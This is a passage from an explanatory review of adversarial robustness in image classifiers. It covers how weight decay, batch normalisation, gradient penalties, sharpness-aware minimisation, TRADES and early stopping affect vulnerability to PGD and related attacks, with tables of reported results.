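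They also trained ResNet18, a deep image classifier, from scratch to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Networks trained with all ten labels kept higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks than those trained with two, even though both were tested on the two-way task. This agrees with the theory but does not show that averaging causes the fragility of deep networks. Training with ten labels is also far from a complete defence. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked was trained on all ten and still misclassified almost every photograph under attack.

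### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal keep the two coarse labels and change the neurons instead. Their polynomial ReLU replaces a neuron's output with

max(0, wᵀx)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

which is the ordinary ReLU without a bias when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between input and weights, raised to the power p − 1. A higher p therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that are only partly aligned with it.

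This changes what the neurons learn early in training, while their weights are still tiny. Each cluster that activates a neuron pulls the neuron's direction towards its centre, or away from it if the cluster has the other label. The strength of the pull is proportional to the cosine to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron for the good class has a cosine of 0.6 with one good variety and 0.3 with another:

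| | Strength of the two pulls | Effect on the 2:1 alignment |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 : 1 | Becomes more equal |
| p = 2 | 2 : 1 | Stays the same |
| p = 3 | 4 : 1 | Becomes more unequal |

With p = 1 the neuron moves towards the average of the two varieties, while with p = 3 it moves towards the variety it already resembles more.

Learning separate directions is not enough on its own to make a network robust. If a network had one ordinary ReLU neuron per variety and no biases, an attacker could slightly activate all eight neurons for the bad varieties at once. A change of length 33 would then fool the network, compared with 25 for the averaging network. With p of 2 or more, many weak activations add up to very little, so the attacker has to move the input about halfway towards a single bad variety.

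Min and Vidal calculate the change at which each network fails. For centres of length 100 and tight clusters, their formulas give:

| Number of clusters | Averaging network | One direction per cluster, p ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 71 |
| 16 | 25 | 71 |
| 100 | 10 | 71 |

These figures are for networks that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that training reaches the robust network when p is at least 3. They prove part of this, for the early phase of training on the cluster centres alone, and support the rest with simulations. In 1,000 dimensions with ten clusters, the neurons that mattered most learned the two class averages when p was 1 and all ten centres when p was 3.

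The new activation helped on real images, though not quite for the predicted reason. Min and Vidal trained a network with 500 neurons to tell odd from even MNIST digits. A higher p made the network more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and with p above 1 it was also slightly more accurate on untouched digits than the ordinary ReLU network. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and the activation also helped when the network had to name the digit, a task without hidden subclasses. They suggest that the new activation keeps the network's internal signals more varied. A very large p can make gradients vanish, which hampers training. It might also hamper gradient-based attacks, so part of the measured gain in robustness could be an artefact.

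### Limits of the theorems

The theorems about networks all cover two-layer networks and assume clusters much tidier than most real data. For example, with 10,000 readings and 16 centres exactly at right angles, the assumption of Frei and colleagues allows random variation of only about 1.7 in length around centres of length 100. It also ensures that a linear classifier could separate the two classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier works.

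Li and colleagues' proof restricts the number of dimensions, d, even more strongly. It needs d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, and for ten clusters k¹⁰ is ten billion. Their simulation showed averaging with 3,072 dimensions, so the requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the phenomenon. They also fix the second layer's weights and start the first layer's close to zero.

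Frei and colleagues' result requires neither of those conditions and holds at any width, so adding neurons does not help. But it describes the limit of infinite training time, and convergence to that limit can be as slow as in the linear case. Li and colleagues prove a finite-time result, though for a much narrower class of networks.

### Whether weight decay would help

Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights, the same quantity that the margin problem minimises. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an ℓ2 penalty leads to the same largest-margin direction as its strength approaches zero, whereas a fixed penalty generally leads to a different direction. In a linear classifier trained only on the 16 mango centres, even a fixed penalty leaves the direction unchanged, because by symmetry every centre gets the same share of the weight at any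 penalty strength λ.

A short calculation, which does not come from these papers, suggests that weight decay also favours averaging in a two-layer ReLU network. Suppose the network must give every good centre a score of 1 and every bad centre a score of −1. For a given output, the sum of a neuron's squared weights is smallest when its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. If the neuron points straight at one centre of length 100, this sum must be at least 0.02, so 16 such neurons have a total of 0.32. A neuron that points towards the average of eight centres needs a larger sum, 0.057, because it is less well aligned with each of them. However, two of these neurons are enough, so the total is only 0.11.

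The averaging network's penalty is therefore almost three times smaller, and this advantage grows in proportion to √k. The network with 16 neurons would also need biases to be robust, which would increase its penalty if biases are included. The calculation compares two solutions on idealised data and does not show which network training with weight decay produces, but it gives no reason to expect that a stronger penalty would lead to the robust network.

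## Standard regularisers in deep networks under attack

Researchers have strengthened ordinary regularisers in real networks and then attacked those networks. Stronger weight decay makes some small networks harder to fool, but the benefit is much less clear in larger ones. Batch normalisation can improve accuracy on new data while making a network easier to fool. Some apparent gains in robustness may be due to weak attacks.

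### Weight decay in LeNet

Tanay and Griffin trained two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image), to recognise the ten MNIST digits. The versions differed only in weight decay, which was 0.0001 for one and 0.1 for the other. The version with stronger decay had a test error of 1.2%, against 1.6% for the other, and its training and test errors were nearly equal. Its filters were also smoother, and some were clean edge detectors.

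Tanay and Griffin then took one image of each digit and altered it by gradient ascent until the network classified it as the next digit, with a median confidence of 0.95. Strong weight decay lowers a network's confidence, which could by itself make larger changes necessary. To remove this difference, they first rescaled each network's scores so that its median confidence on untouched test images was also 0.95. The network with strong decay still needed larger changes, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and those changes looked more meaningful to people.

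This is what the chain predicts, but the comparison covers only ten images and does not report robust accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an ℓ1 penalty on a different network for MNIST. A penalty of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, while smaller penalties did not help. Tanay and Griffin also found that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. They suspect this limit may be fundamental, because weight decay protects a network only to the extent that the network behaves linearly around each image.

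### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on networks follow the gradient of the loss. If the gradient gives no useful direction, the attack fails even when adversarial examples exist nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a fragile network look robust.

Overconfidence is one cause. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a score 5.5 higher than the other. The gradient of the logistic loss is then proportional to 1/(1 + e^5.5), or about 0.004. Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by 20 doesn't change the network's answers, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. But the score difference is now 110, and the factor falls to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a zero gradient, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears perfectly robust.

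The loss can also curve so sharply that its gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. A single-step attack may then miss an error that a multi-step attack would find. Galloway and colleagues criticise two earlier defences because researchers had tested them only with single-step attacks. They point out that making a network less linear can improve its results against such attacks without making it generalise better.

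To check for hidden gradients, researchers can use attacks that need no gradients, or build adversarial examples on one network and try them on another. They can also raise the perturbation budget and check that accuracy falls to zero, as it should once an attacker can change an image completely.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard test, introduced after stronger attacks had defeated many defences that relied on hidden gradients. Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so it would still work in the example above. Another component, Square Attack, does not use gradients, which *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial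 Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives as a reason to trust the results. But AutoAttack cannot prove that a network is robust, as *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) notes.

The tests of weight decay, gradient penalties and batch normalisation described here date from 2018 to 2020 and used older attacks, so their robust accuracies are more useful for comparing networks than for judging how safe any one network is.

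### A small network with weight decay on CIFAR-10

Galloway and colleagues compared a four-layer convolutional network with a WideResNet image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. The small network was trained with a weight decay of 0.001 and had about 185,000 parameters, 0.4% as many as the WideResNet.

The small network was also trained with label smoothing and, according to the description of its training, with PGD examples after the first 50 passes through the data, so its results do not show the effect of weight decay alone. Comparing it with the same network trained without decay is a better test. Under a 20-step PGD attack with ℓ∞ budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. The network without decay did better at larger budgets, where accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

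The comparison with the WideResNet depends on the attack. Two of the tests limit the ℓ0 "norm", which counts how many values change, regardless of the size of each change.

| Attack | Small network with decay | Adversarially trained WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget up to 40/255 | Less accurate | More accurate |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget above 40/255 | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Random swaps of 26% of pixel values | 63.1% accurate | 31.7% accurate |
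| Targeted changes to at most 1% of values | Attack succeeds in 26.9% of attempts | Attack succeeds in 28.4% of attempts |

These results are weak evidence that the small network is more robust. The PGD attack took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value by at most 40/255 from its random starting point. At larger budgets it could not search the whole allowed range, and changes of that size are easy to see. The random swaps test robustness to noise rather than to an attack. The targeted changes are an attack, but the difference is only 1.5 points on 100 images, compared with 13 points on an earlier sample of ten.

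Hidden gradients probably do not explain the small network's results at ordinary budgets. PGD damaged the network only slightly more than single-step FGSM did, which suggests that its loss is close to linear around each image.

### Why large gradients make a network vulnerable

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain much of a network's vulnerability by the size of its loss gradient. If an attacker changes an input x by a small δ, the loss L changes by approximately ∇ₓL · δ. This expression is linear in δ, so the dual-norm rule for linear models applies:

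largest increase in loss ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖*

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The approximation becomes exact as ε approaches zero, but it can fail for larger changes.

They then calculated how the gradient depends on d, the number of input values. Developers usually give each neuron random starting weights with a variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the signal at about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight therefore has size 1/√d. Suppose an attacker changes every input to a single neuron by ε and chooses each sign to match the weight. The d small effects add up to about

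d · ε · 1/√d = ε√d

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and the attack shifts the neuron's output by about 55ε. If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel and the typical shift would be about ε. For a photograph 256 pixels wide, the attack's effect rises to about 443ε, while the effect of random noise stays the same. Starting with weights of size 1/d would remove this growth, but the signal would fade from layer to layer and a deep network could not train.

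Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at the start of training, vulnerability grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs, for a wide range of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones. The proof does not cover residual networks, in which some signals skip layers. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights becoming smaller as d rises.

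The theorem describes only the random starting weights, so training could remove this dependence. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels across by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on untouched images hardly changed with size, but the gradients still grew roughly in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with them. The enlarged photographs contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability comes from the networks, not a harder task.

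Stronger regularisation weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but began to fall as the dependence disappeared. However, this experiment regularised by training on PGD examples, not by weight decay. The attack budget was also only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### Penalising the gradient

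If large gradients make a network vulnerable, a natural remedy is to penalise them directly. Suppose a developer trains on each input and its attacked version with equal weight. The average of the two losses is approximately

½L + ½(L + ε‖∇ₓL‖*) = L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖*

Training on small attacks is therefore nearly the same as adding a gradient penalty. This penalises the model's sensitivity to its input at each training example, unlike weight decay, which penalises large weights whatever their effect.

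The idea is older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun proposed penalising the ℓ2 norm of the gradient in 1991, under the name double backpropagation. They argued that a network less sensitive to changes in its input should generalise better. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived the method in 2018 as a defence against attacks. This history fits the chain, since a method meant to improve generalisation also turned out to be a defence.

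Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one convolutional network with different methods and strengths, then attacked them with PGD, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with similar average gradients were about equally vulnerable, whichever method they were trained with. For the same loss of accuracy, the gradient penalties gave as much protection as training on PGD examples.

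Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient worked about as well as penalising the ℓ2 norm. In linear models, by contrast, matching the penalty to the attack can matter a great deal. Across the networks in this experiment, the two norms were almost exactly proportional, so reducing one also reduced the other.

A gradient penalty could hide gradients, because it can flatten the loss at each training image while leaving it steep a short distance away. The close match with PGD training makes this unlikely at the tested budget, and other attacks gave similar results. But that budget is about a sixth of 8/255, the usual choice for ℓ∞ tests. The first-order approximation becomes less reliable as the budget grows, so the experiment does not show that gradient penalties work as well as PGD training at 8/255.

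The penalty also protects training images better than new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, even after adversarial training. As training continued, the gradients shrank on training images and grew on test images. A network can therefore overfit in its sensitivity to small changes as well as in its answers.

### Early stopping and the choice of measure

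The same experiments show that the best time to stop training depends on how a developer measures overfitting. Test error fell throughout training, so by that measure the networks never overfitted. But their average cross-entropy on test images began to rise from about the 40th pass through the data. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. The networks were making fewer mistakes but becoming more confident in those that remained.

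Vulnerability rose along with the cross-entropy. Stopping training at the lowest test cross-entropy would give a more robust network than stopping at the lowest test error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the last few points of accuracy required much larger gradients. Early stopping therefore supports the chain if we measure overfitting by cross-entropy, but undermines it if we use error.

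### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation takes each neuron's signal h, subtracts the average μ over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation σ. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, both of which the network learns:

γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

The small constant c prevents division by zero. Developers use batch normalisation mainly to make training faster and more stable. It also regularises the network, because each example's signals depend on which other examples happen to be in the batch. In some cases this makes dropout unnecessary, as Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018) note in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*.

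In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained or downloaded image classifiers with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20-step PGD. VGG is a family of convolutional networks, and SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five guesses.

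| Network and data | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG, 16 layers, ImageNet | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

Batch normalisation raised accuracy on untouched images in every row and lowered it under attack. In the CIFAR-10 VGG network, it also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 1.1 points. This network therefore generalised better by both common measures, test accuracy and the train-test gap, but became easier to fool. The WideResNet used for comparison still had one batch normalisation layer, so that row probably understates the effect.

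The table gives a second reason not to judge robustness by test accuracy. Without batch normalisation, the WideResNet was almost 7 percentage points more accurate than the VGG network on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but less than half as accurate under attack.

One explanation from Galloway and colleagues is that batch normalisation discards information about the average and spread of each neuron's signals, which makes it harder for the network to preserve the distances between inputs. Judging from the formula, batch normalisation may also amplify small perturbations. If a neuron's signal has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across the batch, dividing by it magnifies the signal a hundredfold, unless the learned scale γ reverses this. An attacker who can shift the signal by 0.01 can then move the result by a full standard deviation. Whitening caused a similar problem in Tanay and Griffin's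 linear classifiers.

Galloway and colleagues used mild attacks, with a budget of about 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and did not intend them as a formal security test. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 lowered the accuracy of one deeper network by only 0.4 points, so the 20-step attack had probably caused most of the accuracy loss that PGD could cause.

Hidden gradients could still have made the networks without batch normalisation look more robust than they were. To check this, Galloway and colleagues built adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tested them on another. Examples built on an 11-layer network with batch normalisation left a 13-layer network without it 58.2% accurate. Examples built on the 13-layer network left the 11-layer one 42.9% accurate. They conclude that the networks without batch normalisation really are more robust.

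Their other figures make this less clear. When the examples came from the 11-layer network without batch normalisation, the 13-layer network without it did worse than the 13-layer network with it (37.8% against 42.9%). Adversarial examples seem to transfer best between networks of the same kind, which could explain much of the difference. Random noise is better evidence because it does not use gradients. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, batch normalisation also lowered the VGG networks' accuracy on noisy images by 5 to 6 points.

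### Weight decay with and without batch normalisation

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalisation in their CIFAR-10 networks. Galloway and colleagues suspected that this had strengthened the link between image size and vulnerability, and that weight decay could remove that link. They enlarged MNIST digits and trained a network with two hidden layers on them, choosing the weight decay for each image size by tuning a linear model. Their attack took 100 gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values.

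| Image width and decay | Clean, without batch norm | Attacked, without batch norm | Clean, with batch norm | Attacked, with batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels, no decay | 98.0% | 66.7% | 97.9% | 22.9% |
| 56 pixels, no decay | 98.2% | 53.2% | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 pixels, decay | 97.6% | 87.9% | 96.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 pixels, no decay | 98.3% | 47.6% | 98.3% | 6.1% |
| 84 pixels, decay | 97.0% | 87.9% | 93.3% | 65.1% |

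Without weight decay, larger images made networks both with and without batch normalisation easier to fool, so batch normalisation was not the only cause. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was almost the same at 56 and 84 pixels. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's earlier finding that enlarging digits does not in itself make a linear classifier more vulnerable.

At 56 pixels, weight decay raised accuracy under attack by 35 points in the network without batch normalisation and by 58 points in the network with it. Hidden gradients are unlikely to explain these gains. Weight decay keeps scores small, so overconfidence would be more likely to hide the gradients of the networks trained without it and make those networks look more robust than they are.

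In both kinds of network, however, decay reduced accuracy on untouched digits, so a developer who compared these networks only on those digits would choose no decay and get a much more fragile network. In LeNet, by contrast, strong decay improved both test error and robustness. The usual advice for batch normalisation adds to the problem, because its inventors suggested that developers who use it could reduce other regularisation. Doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly, but at 56 pixels, the network with batch normalisation and no decay was 8.6% accurate under attack, against 87.9% for the one with decay and no batch normalisation.

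### Weight decay in ResNet-18

Results from a deeper network are less encouraging. In *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The networks with weight decay did worse under attack than the one without any penalty. In a two-layer network on MNIST, weight decay made almost no difference.

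A difference in the strength of the decay may explain why the MNIST result seems to contradict the other tests. Tanay and Griffin used a decay of 0.1, while Ziyin and colleagues used at most 0.005 in their experiments with wrong labels. If the decay was similarly weak in the attack tests, it may not have restrained the weights enough to affect robustness. ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, which largely cancels the effect of shrinking the weights before it. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay does not reliably protect a modern network, but it does not show why.

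Ziyin and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, volumization, which pulls weights back when they leave a fixed interval around zero. It appeared much more robust than weight decay. But on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack stopped falling once the budget exceeded 0.09, although a larger budget should always give an attacker more ways to succeed. On MNIST, one version did equally well against FGSM and PGD. The CIFAR-10 plateau is a common sign of hidden gradients, and ruling them out would require an attack that doesn't use gradients.

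### Dropout and label smoothing

Dropout disturbs a network's internal signals at random during training, while an attacker chooses the most harmful disturbance. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa illustrate the difference by disturbing the signals in every layer of a trained VGG network. Random disturbances left two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs clearly separable, but disturbances of the same strength that followed the loss gradient mixed the classes together. This fits the calculation for a single neuron, in which random changes mostly cancel and chosen ones add up. It may also explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout did not significantly reduce vulnerability.

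Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa propose replacing random disturbances with adversarial ones. Their method saves the sign of the gradient at each layer for one batch of images and adds a small multiple of it to that layer's signals for the next batch. They report that this regularises more strongly than dropout and makes networks more robust. In a small test on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, their method raised test accuracy from 39.5% to 43.3%, while training on FGSM examples raised it to only 40.5%.

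However, FGSM training protected the network slightly better against attacks than the layerwise method, which generalised best in this test. FGSM training made the network less sensitive to changes in every direction, including those that carry useful information. The layerwise method mainly reduced sensitivity in directions that contributed little to the network's response, which improved accuracy more but robustness less.

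Label smoothing can help a little. *DeepTrust* (2025) tested it on networks that detect malicious Android apps, using the same design, starting weights and training settings for each network and varying only the smoothing. Smoothing of 0.1 or 0.2 improved detection under attacks on the apps' features, while heavy smoothing made it worse. Performance without an attack stayed about the same, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the best setting. Unlike in standard label smoothing, the smoothed labels came partly from a random forest's predictions, so the gain may come from what the random forest had learned about the apps rather than from making the networks less confident.

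Mouton and colleagues' medical image classifiers used the standard form and still failed almost completely under attack, so any protection it gave was far too weak.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. At each training step, it finds the change to the weights, of length at most ρ, that raises the loss most, and trains the network to reduce the loss at those changed weights. Researchers developed SAM to improve accuracy on new data. Unlike adversarial training, it does not alter the training images.

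Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained with SAM were more robust than normally trained ones, with no loss of accuracy on untouched images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same effect. This is one of the more promising results for the idea that reducing overfitting makes a model rely on better cues, since a method designed only for generalisation also improved robustness.

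A short calculation, which does not come from these papers, suggests why changing the weights might help. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The gradient with respect to W then has length ‖g‖ · ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. It follows that

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖∇_W L‖ / ‖x‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. To first order, SAM penalises the gradient with respect to all the weights, including W. Reducing that gradient also lowers the limit on the input gradient, provided that W does not grow enough to cancel the gain.

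A network can also reduce both gradients by becoming more confident, which does not make it harder to fool. In the example of hidden gradients, multiplying the last layer's weights by 20 made the gradients vanish but removed no adversarial examples. Tests of SAM therefore need attacks that do not depend on the scale of the network's scores, such as those in AutoAttack.

Wei and colleagues explain that SAM and adversarial training use perturbations of different strengths, and so balance accuracy and robustness differently. They recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training only in certain cases, such as when a developer cannot accept lower accuracy on ordinary images or the computation needed to generate attacks throughout training.

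## Adversarial training as a regulariser

Adversarial training targets robustness directly by attacking the training inputs at every step, whereas weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation affect it only indirectly. In linear regression, adversarial training has nearly the same effect as a ridge or lasso penalty. In deep networks it is one of the strongest practical defences, but a network can overfit to attacked inputs too, so it still needs ordinary regularisation.

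### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low loss on the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise

Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where f is the network with weights θ, L is the loss and δ is the attacker's change to training input xᵢ. The attacker's maximum sits inside the developer's minimum, which gives the objective its name. No simple formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so developers approximate it, usually with PGD. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each of their training steps works like this:

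1. Take a batch of photographs and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run ten steps of PGD, each of which moves every colour value by 2/255.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked photographs, then discard those photographs.

The ten attack steps need ten extra gradient calculations for every update of the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

Relying on a cue that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget raises the loss on attacked images, however well the cue predicts the label on unaltered photographs. Adversarial training therefore restricts which cues a network can use to fit its data, whereas weight decay restricts the size of the weights.

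### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a method called TRADES on the split of robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, the mistakes that appear only under attack. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term compares the prediction for the untouched input with the label. The second compares the predictions with and without the attack, and does not use the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains that in practice D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. If p is a class's probability without the attack and p′ its probability under attack, the divergence is the sum of p′ · ln(p′/p) over the classes.

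The weight β determines how heavily the loss penalises the use of a fragile cue. Suppose a two-class network that uses the cue gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers this to 0.6. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. If the network did not use the cue and gave both classes 0.5, the first term would be 0.69 and the divergence zero. At β = 1, the total loss is 0.42 with the cue and 0.69 without it, so training favours using the cue. At β = 6, the loss with the cue rises to 1.97, so training favours not using it.

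Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each model with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered standard accuracy by about 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 1. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, going from the lowest β to the highest lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by almost 5, so the trade-off depends heavily on the data.

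Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which making a classifier robust reduces its ordinary accuracy to chance. The input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between adjacent strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can move any input into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier to the second.

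They also compared TRADES with two regularisers that do not search for the worst change. One penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for a copy with random noise, which is the second term of TRADES with random noise in place of the attack. On CIFAR-10 it gave a standard accuracy of 94.6% and a robust accuracy of 0.15%. The other, the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez, gave 95.3% and 0%, while TRADES with β = 6 gave 84.9% and 56.6%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that gradient penalties protected as well as PGD training at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, but that the protection was gone at 3.1%. A stronger gradient penalty might have done better, but these results suggest that at the usual budget a network becomes robust only if training searches for harmful changes.

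### Robust overfitting

Long training rarely harms an ordinary network's accuracy on new images, but it can badly harm an adversarially trained network's robustness. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the robust error after every pass through the data. They lowered the learning rate in stages, as is usual, at passes 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the robust error on test images dropped to 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust error on training images kept falling, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

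The same pattern appeared on other data sets and with other attacks:

| Data | Budget | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother but did not stop the error from rising, and the lowest error was higher than with the sudden reduction.

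A model can overfit to cues that withstand attack. Suppose one bad mango in the buyer's record has a large dent near the stalk. A seller cannot hide the dent within the budget, so a model that has memorised "a dent there means bad" still classifies that mango correctly under attack. But if dents near the stalk have nothing to do with taste, the rule does not help the model classify new fruit. Adversarial training removes cues that an attacker can erase, so it leaves this one in place. Overfitting does not require wrong labels either, since Donhauser and colleagues found that regularisation improves robust error even without noise.

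The obvious remedy is to stop training early. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured the robust error on them during training, and kept the version with the lowest error. Its robust test error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% they would have got by using the test images to choose the version.

Early stopping also accounts for most of the apparent advantage of the TRADES objective over plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, against 53.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, they got 42.3% under the same kind of attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

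### How other regularisers compared

Rice and colleagues then tested whether other regularisers could replace early stopping. Cutout hides a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. They chose the best strength for each method.

| Method | Lowest robust test error | At the end of training |
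|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of the other methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Weak penalties let the network overfit, and penalties strong enough to prevent this made it underfit. Combining the other methods with early stopping added little, as the middle column shows. The exception was the semi-supervised method, which uses more data and helped most, lowering the error by more than six points when combined with early stopping. Its robust error fluctuated widely from one pass to the next, which explains most of the difference between its two figures.

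### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, looked for a better compromise between overfitting and underfitting. They found the same problem with constant decay, in that low values led to robust overfitting and high values stopped the network from fitting the data. Their method recalculates the decay at every training step t:

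λₜ = c · ‖∇L‖ / ‖W‖

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights W, ‖W‖ is the length of the weights, and c is a constant that the developer chooses. Decay pulls the weights towards zero with strength λₜ‖W‖, which is always c times the length of the loss gradient. With c = 0.022, the value used on CIFAR-10, decay is 2.2% as strong as the loss gradient throughout training. Constant decay, however, can come to dominate as the loss gradient shrinks, and may have almost no effect when the gradient is large.

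The table compares the two kinds of decay in adversarially trained networks, with each kind tuned separately and early stopping used for both. It gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Data | Standard, constant decay | Standard, adaptive decay | Robust, constant decay | Robust, adaptive decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
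| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
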